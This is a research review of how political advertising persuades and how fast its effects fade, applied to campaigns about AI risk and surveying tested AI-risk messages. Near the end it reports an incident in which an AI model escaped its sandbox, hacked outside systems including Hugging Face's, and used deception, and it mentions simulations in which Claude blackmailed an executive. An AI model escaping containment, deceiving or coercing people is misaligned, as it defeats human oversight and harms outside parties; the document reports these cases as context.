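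Hill and colleagues estimated that the effect of presidential ads in 2000 had a half-life of about four days, and that the effect of ads in the 2006 races had a half-life of one to two days. Their similar tests on the 2012 presidential election gave about three days. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on which curve the researchers fit to the data. The formula above assumes that an effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, which gave a half-life of 11 days for 2000. A curve that drops steeply at first and then levels off gave 2 days, and fit the presidential data slightly better.

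The choice of half-life matters a good deal for a group that expects to wait for a bill. The table shows how much of an initial 4-point effect would remain under each half-life. The last row uses a half-life for opinion on a policy, about 30 days, which Hill and colleagues read from another team's graph of how reports of casualties reduced support for the Iraq War.

| Half-life | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 90 days |
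|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.4 points | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 4 days | 1.2 points | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| 11 days | 2.6 points | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 30 days | 3.4 points | 2.1 | 0.5 |

In the model by Hill and colleagues, effects that were larger at first faded faster. When people saw a candidate's ads twice a day and the opponent's once, the candidate gained about 2.5 points that day in a lower-level race, which faded faster than the half-point gain in a presidential race. Less educated voters also moved further than others at first and moved back sooner. A group that picks its ads by the size of the immediate reaction could therefore end up with a message that people forget quickly.

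### A short burst or a steady campaign

The formula also shows what happens when a group keeps advertising. Suppose each day's ads add half a point of support and the half-life is four days. Every morning 84% of yesterday's effect remains, and the new ads add to it. Support is up 2.2 points after a week and 3.1 points after four weeks. It then stops rising, because each day's half-point only replaces what people have forgotten. If the group stops buying ads, the gain drops to about 1.6 points within four days and to almost nothing in a month.

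Now suppose the group runs the same four weeks of ads in one week, at four times the daily volume. If four times the ads have four times the effect, support rises by 8.8 points by the end of that week, but less than a tenth of a point remains four weeks later. Both schedules produce a total of about 88 point-days (a point-day is a change of one percentage point in opinion for one day), but the burst concentrates them in a shorter period.

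A candidate should therefore save money for the last week. But this arithmetic overstates the benefit of a burst, because each additional viewing on the same day adds less than the one before. In the model that Hill and colleagues used, four viewings a day have only about 2.3 times the effect of one, which would lower the peak from 8.8 points to about 5. An issue group that does not know when the legislature will vote has a harder choice between paying for ads every month to maintain support and saving most of its money until a committee schedules the bill.

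Hill and colleagues conclude that in races below the presidency, a candidate's advertising wins votes only temporarily. They give the example of Meg Whitman, who ran for governor of California in 2010 and outspent her opponent, Jerry Brown, by $140 million to $25 million. Whitman advertised heavily over the summer and led until mid-September, but Brown then began to spend and won easily.

### Effects that lasted

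Hill and colleagues found that 5–10% of a presidential ad's initial effect remained six weeks later, depending on the decay curve used. These small effects add up over many weeks of advertising. About half of the total effect on Election Day in 2000 came from ads in the last week, and the other half from the five weeks before. With a simple four-day half-life, 70% would have come from the last week. The half-life formula is therefore a fair guide to the first days after an ad, but it probably understates the lasting effect of a long campaign.

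Hill and colleagues favour the explanation that people form opinions in two ways. Most of the time, people answer a question from whatever comes to mind, and an ad affects the answer only while they remember it. But some people, on some topics, weigh a message as they hear it and adjust their general view, and the new view can last after they forget the ad. An online experiment by Chong and Druckman, which Hill and colleagues cite, fits this account. Strong arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but 21 days later most of the change had disappeared, except among the small group who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think hard. If that holds for AI, an ad that gives viewers something to reason about would persuade fewer people than an emotional one, but a larger share of them would stay persuaded.

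The effects of conversations may last longer than those of ads. Canvassers from the group Working America raised support for their candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points, according to *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). In the last week of the race, more than a month after the visits, the estimated effect was still 9 points, but too few people answered that second survey to rule out chance. The same group's 6-point gain in a Washington state legislative race had mostly disappeared by the end.

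Other effects look permanent only because the message is constantly repeated. Americans encounter partisan arguments every day, so their influence persists, even though the effect of each one might fade within a week.

### The average across field experiments

Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact in American elections with nine of their own. The contact included mail, phone calls, canvassing, television and online ads. For contact in the last two months of a general election, the pooled effect on people's choice of candidate was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The most optimistic reading of the data was one in 175, and they concluded that their best estimate was zero.

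Their own studies, all with Working America, addressed an obvious objection to earlier null results, that voters may never have noticed the message. Canvassers talked face to face with everyone in the study, giving half of them the campaign's message and the other half an unrelated one. The surveys came separately, by mail and online, so that people would not connect them with the visit. The message still had no effect on average in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. The canvassers were evidently skilled, since they won over voters in Philadelphia and raised turnout in North Carolina by almost 2 points.

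The researchers found two kinds of exception. The first occurred when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and the voters were surveyed soon afterwards. In late August 2016, the canvassers raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio by about 6 points. Closer to the election, the increase was no longer detectable among the same voters, and a repeat of the canvass that autumn had no effect. Perry's television ads followed the same pattern when the campaign ran them again later in the year.

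The other exception involved a candidate with an unusually unpopular position and a group that paid to identify the voters who would object to it. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The letters moved their votes 3.9 points away from him. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Black voters seemed to move toward the Democrat and white voters away, so the canvassing group took many white voters off its list. Kalla and Broockman warn that these results could be flukes, and few campaigns could afford the surveys and experiments behind them.

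They attribute the overall pattern to party labels and competing messages. By October, voters have heard most of what they care to know, and the candidate's party settles much of the rest. Effects were larger where voters had no party label to rely on. The pooled estimate was 4.5 points in primaries, with a margin of error that included zero, and 3.2 points on ballot measures, with a margin that did not. Television ads may have smaller effects. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Online Appendix to Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising*, estimate that in the 2000 Democratic presidential primary, an extra 1,000 gross rating points of positive ads, or about ten viewings per person, added 1.5 points to a candidate's vote, and that the same amount of attack ads added about 2.5.

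The finding of zero effect is least certain for the kind of advertising that AI-risk groups buy. Of the 29 estimates behind the 0.13 figure, two were for television ads and two for online ads, and all four had margins of error wide enough to include an effect of 1 point.

### Two large tests on social media

Most field experiments measure the effect of one letter or one visit. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) recounts a pollster's comparison of this to feeding one group a single potato chip and then testing their health. The paper's own experiment tested a whole campaign. In 2020 the left-leaning nonprofit Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It aimed the ads at persuadable voters who did not follow politics closely, and withheld them from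 a random group. The study covered 2 million people, and those in the advertising group got an average of 754 impressions each.

Measured by official voting records, the campaign's effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Ballots are secret, so Aggarwal and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had switched sides. The ads also ran in the states where voters were already seeing the most political advertising, and might have had a larger effect where voters saw less.

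*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed political ads instead of adding them. It studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. Meta, which owns both platforms, cooperated but had no power to block the results. For the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign, a random share of participants saw no political ads in their feeds. The rest saw them as usual, with an average of 132 on Facebook over the period.

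The removal had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, participation, turnout or views of the candidates. The estimates were precise enough to rule out small effects. For example, Allcott and colleagues could rule out a change in opinion of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to 1% of voters switching sides.

This test covered the ads that campaigns chose to show people. Only 26% of the presidential ads aimed to persuade, while about 46% asked for donations. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's ads, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. AI-risk ads aimed at people likely to click could have the same problem.

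### Why surveys and field experiments seem to disagree

Survey experiments almost guarantee that participants pay attention to an ad. In experiments by Coppock and colleagues, 92–95% of the people who saw a campaign ad remembered seeing one. Participants also answer before they have time to forget the ad or hear the other side, and some may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

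Attention and forgetting alone could account for much of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues found an effect of 1.2 points for lower-level races in 2020. If only half the audience pays attention at home, and a pollster calls two weeks later, a four-day half-life would leave 9% of the effect. A single viewing would then have a measured effect of 1.2 × 0.5 × 0.09, or about 0.05 of a point. To have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, a researcher would need about 14 million people in each group. A field experiment of ordinary size would therefore detect no effect, even if the survey experiment had correctly measured the effect in the first few minutes.

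These factors can't explain the canvassing results, because the canvassers had everyone's attention and in Florida and Missouri the surveys followed soon after the visits. Kalla and Broockman think competing messages are the reason, but other findings only partly support this. When Coppock and colleagues tested the same ads in different months of 2016, they worked about equally well each time. The difference between early and late contact is also uncertain. Perry's ads gained him about 5 points in January and 1 point when they ran later, but the margins of error are so wide that the two results could reflect the same true effect. The researchers could clearly distinguish the early result from the late one only in Ohio.

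Part of the disagreement is over wording, since one team calls its estimate zero and another calls it small, and both could be describing an effect of the same size. Kalla and Broockman estimated an effect of 0.28 points for letters, television and other impersonal contact near an election, with a range from −0.27 to 0.83. That range includes the 0.7 and 0.8 points that the survey experiments found for presidential ads.

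### When a small effect is enough

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. An effect far too small for any experiment to detect can decide an election that close. Hill and colleagues estimate that Bush's advertising lead in the last week was worth about 0.6 of a point in the battleground markets. In 2006 the Republican Deborah Pryce held a House seat in Ohio by less than one point, after a final week of heavy advertising that they estimate was worth about 2 points.

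An ad whose effect fades within days can still change votes if it airs just before an election. Using county voting returns from 2000, Hill and colleagues found that seeing an ad the day before the election influenced the vote about 28 times as much as seeing one in the previous six weeks. The Cato Institute's brief on the Facebook and Instagram experiment points out that even ads with a minimal effect may still have been worth buying if they were cheap enough.

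The argument is sound for elections, but it depends on a close vote on a set date, and there is no such vote on AI safety standards. When 86% of adults favour independent standards, a rise to 87% doesn't decide anything, and no law takes effect because a poll passes 50%. A small effect could matter in the same way if a state put AI regulation on the ballot, or if AI became an issue in a tight Senate race. Otherwise, an AI-risk group needs either a change in public opinion large enough for legislators to notice or a small number of people who will act.

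### From candidates to policies

The finding of zero effect in general elections transfers poorly to AI because it depends on voters having a party label to follow. In September 2026, more Americans trusted neither party on AI than trusted either one. That makes AI policy more like a ballot measure, and people who haven't thought much about an issue may be easier to persuade. But the 3.2-point effect for ballot measures is an unreliable guide to AI ads, since 12 of the 23 estimates behind it come from a single study of mail. If Democrats and Republicans settle on opposite positions, ads about AI will probably work more like ads about candidates.

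The effects of ads about AI risk are likely to fade too. Opinion drifted back in both the experiments on urban growth and the surveys on Iraq, neither of which involved choosing a candidate. Suppose the ads that the Future of Life Institute launched in February 2026 had raised support by 4 points in the first weeks and then stopped. Even with the slow half-life of 30 days, less than 0.02 of a point would have remained on polling day in November, apart from whatever small part of the effect was durable.

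The advice to test ads before buying airtime also applies here. In several earlier studies, researchers tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again. An AI-risk group could therefore test its ads well before a bill arrives and still trust how the ads ranked.

These experiments offer almost no guidance on whether ads can raise the priority people give an issue, though AI-risk ads have more room to change priority than agreement. Researchers asked people whom they would vote for, how much they liked a candidate or whether they had voted, but not whether an ad had made an issue more important to them. Allcott and colleagues did measure political action, including protests and donations, and found that six weeks without political ads made no difference to it.

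## Do ads work better on issues people have not thought about?

Groups that advertise about AI risk have some reason to expect better results than presidential candidates get. Viewers of ads attacking Donald Trump in 2020 had heard about him every day for years, and most knew which party they would vote for. When people have barely considered a subject, they have fewer beliefs that might conflict with an ad, and no party leader has told them which side they are on. If this argument is right, the average effect of election ads understates what ads about AI risk can achieve, at least until the subject becomes familiar.

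### What people already know

Some simple arithmetic shows why prior knowledge should matter. Suppose a person's opinion is the average of all the messages they have heard, each counting equally. After n messages, one more changes the opinion by

change = (position of the new message − current opinion) / (n + 1)

Suppose someone at 50 on a scale from 0 (leave AI alone) to 100 (prohibit it) sees an ad arguing for 80. Under the formula, they move 10 points if they have heard only two messages before, but half a point if they have heard 59. Two other implications are less welcome for AI-risk groups. The ad doesn't move someone already at 80, however little they know, and people who move easily toward one side's ad can move back about as easily when the other side runs its own.

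Statisticians call this kind of weighing Bayesian updating. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, used the idea to examine why campaigns so often fail to persuade voters. Voters might ignore new information out of party loyalty, or they might respond to it sensibly but already know a lot. The 2020 presidential race allowed a test of these explanations because voters knew more about Donald Trump than about Joe Biden. In four survey experiments with 113,742 people and 291 messages, voters responded more to information about the candidate they knew less well. Messages with more information also worked better, and some voters stopped supporting their own party's candidate.

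That last result matters for AI because it means that a party label doesn't stop people from responding to new facts. The comparison between Trump and Biden is less conclusive, because they differed in more than familiarity. People may have kept their opinions of Trump because they felt strongly about him, regardless of how much they knew. These were also survey experiments about candidates, with participants' attention guaranteed.

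Other tests of election ads have mixed results. In Swayable's archive, ads moved voters more in the lower-level races of 2020 than in the presidential race, where the candidates were better known, which fits the argument. The larger average effect for ballot measures also fits, though it depends heavily on a single study of mail. But Coppock and colleagues found that ads worked about as well in the autumn of 2016 as in the spring, although voters had learned a good deal about the candidates in between. This is a fairly weak test, because both candidates were already famous in the spring.

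### Easy to convince, hard to reach

People who know little about an issue often pay little attention to politics, so they may not notice an ad about it. The political scientist John Zaller included this problem in his 1992 model of public opinion. *Testing the RAS Model*, which applies Zaller's model to Canada's 1988 election on free trade, calls it the most influential theory of how public opinion forms.

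RAS stands for receive, accept, sample. A person receives a message by encountering and understanding it, and then accepts or rejects it. When a pollster calls, the person answers from a sample of the ideas they have accepted, mostly ones that came to mind recently. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

Attentive people receive more messages, but they are also better at spotting those from the other side. According to the teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist a message that clashes with their general outlook only when they know enough to see the clash. A conservative who has never heard a politician discuss safety tests for AI has no way of knowing whether opposing them is the conservative position.

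The table applies the formula to Republicans during an ad campaign for AI safety rules. All the figures are invented.

| Attention to politics | Receive the ad | Accept it if the party has no position | Change their minds | Accept it if the party is opposed | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 5% | 45% | 4.5% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| High | 90% | 50% | 45% | 10% | 9% |

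While the Republican Party has no position on the rules, the most attentive Republicans change their views most because more of them take in the ad. Once the party opposes the rules, attentive Republicans mostly reject the ad and inattentive ones mostly miss it, so moderately attentive Republicans change most.

A group with enough money can raise the share of people who receive its ad. If it buys enough time during football games for 70% of inattentive Republicans to take in the message, about 31% of them change their minds even though their party is opposed. This is a good reason to choose television over online ads aimed at the people most likely to click, since people who click on a long post about AI are probably already paying attention.

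Election studies have reached conflicting results on whether real campaigns work this way. Some find that the least attentive voters move most, some that more attentive voters do, and some find no difference. Zaller's model can fit any of these results if the campaigns differed in intensity, which makes it useful for planning but hard to refute. Heavy spending on inattentive people does not guarantee success. Acronym's hundreds of online ads per person in 2020 had no detectable effect on such voters' overall turnout, though nobody could observe how they voted.

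### Climate ads for Republicans

Americans have argued about climate change for decades, and the parties took sides long ago. In a survey cited in Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*, 22% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats thought global warming should be a high or very high priority. If ads work only on issues where people have few beliefs and the parties haven't taken sides, ads about climate change should fail with Republicans.

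*Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) describes a one-month campaign of online videos for conservatives in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. The researchers surveyed 1,600 residents before and after the campaign. Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, and more of them came to believe that humans were causing it. With 1,600 respondents, the margin of error is wide for an effect of this size, but the effect is at least as large as the average for election ads in survey experiments, and it came from a real campaign.

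The choice of speakers may explain the result. The videos gave facts about climate science from people whom conservatives tend to trust, such as evangelicals and retired members of the military, according to The Journalist's Resource's *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views*. In Zaller's terms, a Republican viewer who hears the facts from a retired officer gets no signal to resist them. Another possible explanation is that many viewers had strong opinions about climate change but had never heard the science explained. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show another group the same facts presented by a Democratic senator.

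An issue doesn't have to be obscure for ads to work. The Alliance for Secure AI used a similar method when it put Steve Bannon in its ad for Fox News viewers, and so did Public First Action with its Republican senators.

However, the gains were in beliefs. The Journalist's Resource reported that Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged that changing people's basic beliefs about climate does not always change their behaviour or the policies they support. It also cited a Pew survey from that spring in which 10% of Republicans and people who lean Republican called climate change a top concern, compared with 49% on the Democratic side. A viewer in Missouri could believe everything the retired officer said and still not consider climate change when voting.

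### Can ads make an issue matter more?

There is little direct evidence on whether ads can raise an issue's salience, but a cautious guess based on Zaller's model is that they can do so briefly. If people answer pollsters from whatever they have thought about recently, an ad about AI should make AI more likely to come to mind until other topics replace it. An ad that gave viewers nothing new to believe could still have this effect.

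AI-risk ads faced severe competition for attention in 2026. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years, and that the share who named it reached a new high in October. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities for the midterms in Gallup's polling. An AI-risk ad could attach AI to one of these concerns instead of competing with them. Blue Rose Research recommends this to politicians, arguing that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a rigged system. But viewers persuaded this way may want guaranteed jobs and a tax on AI companies, and have no particular interest in safety tests.

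Ads may move opinion most easily on issues that voters are not thinking about, but legislators have least to fear from voters on those issues. If a campaign makes its issue prominent, reporters and party leaders pay more attention to it, opponents start to advertise, and people become harder to persuade. A group could still benefit by persuading people early and relying on events to make the issue prominent later. But the persuasion would have to last until then, and most effects of ads fade within weeks.

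### Does AI still qualify?

In an early 2026 presentation, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues, but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. AI was less obscure than the rank suggests. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported from the firm's polling that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion.

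In an April survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 6% put AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to midterm voters, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living.

By October, after public attention to AI surged in September, AI was clearly a mid-ranking issue when pollsters asked about it by name. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The same article cited a Gallup survey in which 30% of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports 50% each for the economy and health care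 on that scale.

When people had to think of an issue themselves, very few named AI. Gallup's long-running *Most Important Problem* question gives no list to choose from, and 1% of respondents named the advance of computers and technology in autumn 2026, the same as in April.

| When | What people answered | AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Top five priorities for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% |
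| Early 2026 | Importance of 39 issues (Blue Rose Research) | 29th |
| October 2026 | Top five priorities for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 21% |
| October 2026 | Among the most important issues for their vote (AP-NORC) | 35% |
| Autumn 2026 | The country's most important problem, in their own words (Gallup) | 1%, for technology in general |

Only the two Navigator results are directly comparable, and we can't tell from a change between December and October how much of the rise came after September. The gap between 35% and 1% suggests that many people care about AI when someone mentions it but rarely bring it up on their own. Ads mention it, so there is still room for them to raise its priority.

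People seem to have more settled views about the dangers of AI than about what to do about them. When Blue Rose asked whether people worried about AI eliminating whole industries, or about a government with no plan for the job losses, only 4% or 5% gave no clear answer. When it asked what government should do, such as whether to put help for displaced workers ahead of incentives for tech companies, or which tax should pay for that help, 22% to 25% were not sure. Choosing between two policies is harder than saying whether you worry, which explains some of the difference.

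Even general attitudes toward AI are sensitive to question wording. In one Blue Rose question, 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 39% were pessimistic. In another, about AI's future development, optimists led by 44% to 41%. Different answer options may explain part of the difference, but Zaller would also expect it from people who make up an answer on the spot.

### Are the parties taking sides?

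Neither party had a settled reputation on AI by the midterms. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In mid-September, Republicans had a small edge on the issue in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). About two weeks later, Democrats led by 2 points in the AP-NORC poll, within its margin of error.

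Voters have begun to divide by party. Labow reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a 22-point gap. YouGov found a similar 24-point gap in the share who considered AI's risks very serious, with independents in between. These gaps are much smaller than the 61-point gap between the parties on the priority of global warming, and a majority of Republicans still want AI to slow down.

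Partisan division also depends on the topic. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI and the protection of workers, but they disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. Voters have heard their parties argue about the environment for years and can apply the same positions to AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's environmental impact grew over the past year. An AI-risk ad that mentions data centers and pollution could therefore divide viewers by party in a way that an ad about human control would not. However, 72% of Americans oppose having a data center built in their own community, so opposition extends beyond Democrats.

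People have now thought about AI in general, but probably not about most specific AI policies. The parties have not yet clearly told their voters what position to take on those policies.

### What this predicts for future ads

Ads that only warn that AI is dangerous should persuade fewer people each year, because most viewers have already heard the warning and agreed with it. These ads would mainly serve as reminders, and sponsors should judge them by whether AI rises among people's priorities. Ads that explain an unfamiliar proposal, such as outside testing before a company releases a model, are more likely to persuade people. If Broockman and Kalla's findings apply to policies, these ads should contain specific facts. Opponents could be equally persuasive by explaining why the proposal is a bad idea, so it could lose an early lead in the polls.

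If the parties do take opposite sides, ads should lose their effect on attentive partisans first. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) proposed a version of an older reception-acceptance model with two opposing streams of messages. Attentive people who receive both streams tend to reject the one that clashes with their outlook, according to the resistance rule in the RAS model, which appeared a year later. Republican viewers who don't follow politics would stay open to persuasion longer, and speakers conservatives trust would matter more than they do now.

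An AI-risk group could test the same ad on new samples every few months to find out which change is under way. A decline in the ad's effect among all viewers would suggest that the message had become familiar. If the decline began with Republicans who follow the news closely, party signals would be the more likely cause.

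## Which messages about AI risk have been tested, and with what results?

Researchers have tested messages about AI risk since at least early 2023, mostly using articles, headlines and talks rather than ads. None of the tests below questioned people again days or weeks later, so they don't show how long the effects last. Randomized tests can show that a message changed opinions. Before-and-after surveys provide weaker evidence, because people who answer the same question before and after a warning can guess which answer the researcher expects. Asking people whether a message changed their minds, or whether it would, is weaker still.

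### Tests with a comparison group

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest tests for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

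In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The presidential ads that Coppock and colleagues tested in 2016 moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points, also on a five-point scale. The larger effect of the headlines fits the idea that people change their minds more easily about unfamiliar subjects, though a belief about what AI can do also differs from liking a candidate. The headline result is less certain because the third experiment also measured this belief on a ten-point scale, where the effect was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

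The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as many critics say. The results showed no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, headlines about extinction seemed to make immediate harms look less serious, but the larger third experiment did not replicate this. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

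Their article covers beliefs about risk but not support for laws. Johanna measured both for a master's dissertation at Oxford, reported in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained how powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

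The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. That support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance.

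Johanna's explanation is that fear increases support for regulation, but that readers found the frightening article less credible. The hopeful one gave them more reason to think regulation would work. This is plausible, but it rests on correlations among readers' answers. Johanna also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter added that with only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

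An experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, suggests that a warning about AI can weaken people's faith in a remedy. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little effect. To check that reading could change views at all, the researchers added a packet called "Doomsday", with excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, and Anthropic's report on simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. The analysis covers 97 people who read the packet and passed a comprehension test.

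On five-point scales, these readers' view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive. However, Hou and colleagues compared the readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and asked different questions before and after on two of the three topics. For example, the later questions on loss of control included whether humans might become unable to turn AI off, which is harder to accept than the claims in the earlier questions. Readers of four neutral packets answered the same questions, so their published averages allow a fairer comparison.

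| Change on a five-point scale | "Doomsday" packet | Neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of AI's effect on society | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Concern about losing control | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

By this comparison, the packet probably did make people more worried about losing control, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Two of the neutral packets were about systems that recommend films and products, which few people expect to take over. Compared with the two packets on language models, the difference is only 0.2. An advertisement would probably have a smaller effect than any of these figures suggest, since participants read seven or eight pages and earned $16.50 for about 38 minutes.

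The fall in confidence in testing is a problem for groups such as the Future of Life Institute, whose chief executive wants outside tests before companies release AI systems. Someone who concludes from an ad that nobody can make AI safe may see little point in a law requiring tests. Johanna's results suggest the ad should also explain what the law would achieve.

### Before-and-after surveys

Alexia Georgiadis ran the earliest test, now mostly of historical interest, for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about such risks. Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023) describes the test. Ten groups of 50 people, American or Dutch, each watched or read one media item, such as a CNN video or a Vox article. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did better than articles. There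 was no control group, and one of the two measures counted people whose estimates fell as unaffected.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Soares, who is president of MIRI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent, rose from 50% to 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people who completed both surveys gave the same answer twice. The median rose more because people chose from seven ranges, and enough of them moved up to shift the middle answer from "40–60%" to "60–80%", which Kestin and Soares treat as 50% and 70%.

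The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates in both surveys. The audience was hardly typical, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, and 40 answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps because some were unimpressed and left.

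Among the 15 people in the audience who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference wasn't simply due to newcomers starting lower. Broockman and Kalla found a similar pattern with presidential candidates. The Harvard groups are tiny, but a MIRI campaign would presumably do better with people who have never heard its argument than with people who follow AI closely.

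### Asking people what moves them

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people each read one of four short texts as part of a survey that took about three minutes. Twenty were friends and family, and the other 80 came from an online panel at a total cost of $125.71. After reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that concern about AI is easy to influence, but respondents were judging their own change of mind, and they had three answer options for "more" and only one for "less". A story about humans gradually losing control scored best, although with 25 readers per text the differences could be due to chance. A pilot like this is a cheap way to choose drafts for a proper experiment.

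*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the strongest and weakest of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about mental health and inequality.

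This method ranks messages well because people can't rate them all excellent. But it measures preference, and people may prefer a message because they already agree with it. A parent who already worries about chatbots may pick the message about children every time without changing any opinion or signing a petition.

### The Hugging Face incident

In late July and mid-August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to scripts about AI risk. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

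Between the two rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public. During a test at OpenAI, an AI model escaped its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. It then hacked outside systems, including those of the hosting company Hugging Face, and used deception. In the second script, Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that first-round participants had dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible.

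The second script started with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then covered the incident, possible catastrophes, and finally specific laws. This order supplies the step that rcc thought MIRI's film lacked.

Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" but gives no number, and a focus group could not provide a reliable one. The groups are small, their members aren't a random sample of the country, and one person's horror can influence the rest of the group. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly with people who use AI, with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. It also acknowledged in the new script that the risk sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator*. Any of these changes could have helped. A proper test would show the leaders'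 warnings to one random half of a large sample and the incident to the other half, with the rest of the script unchanged.

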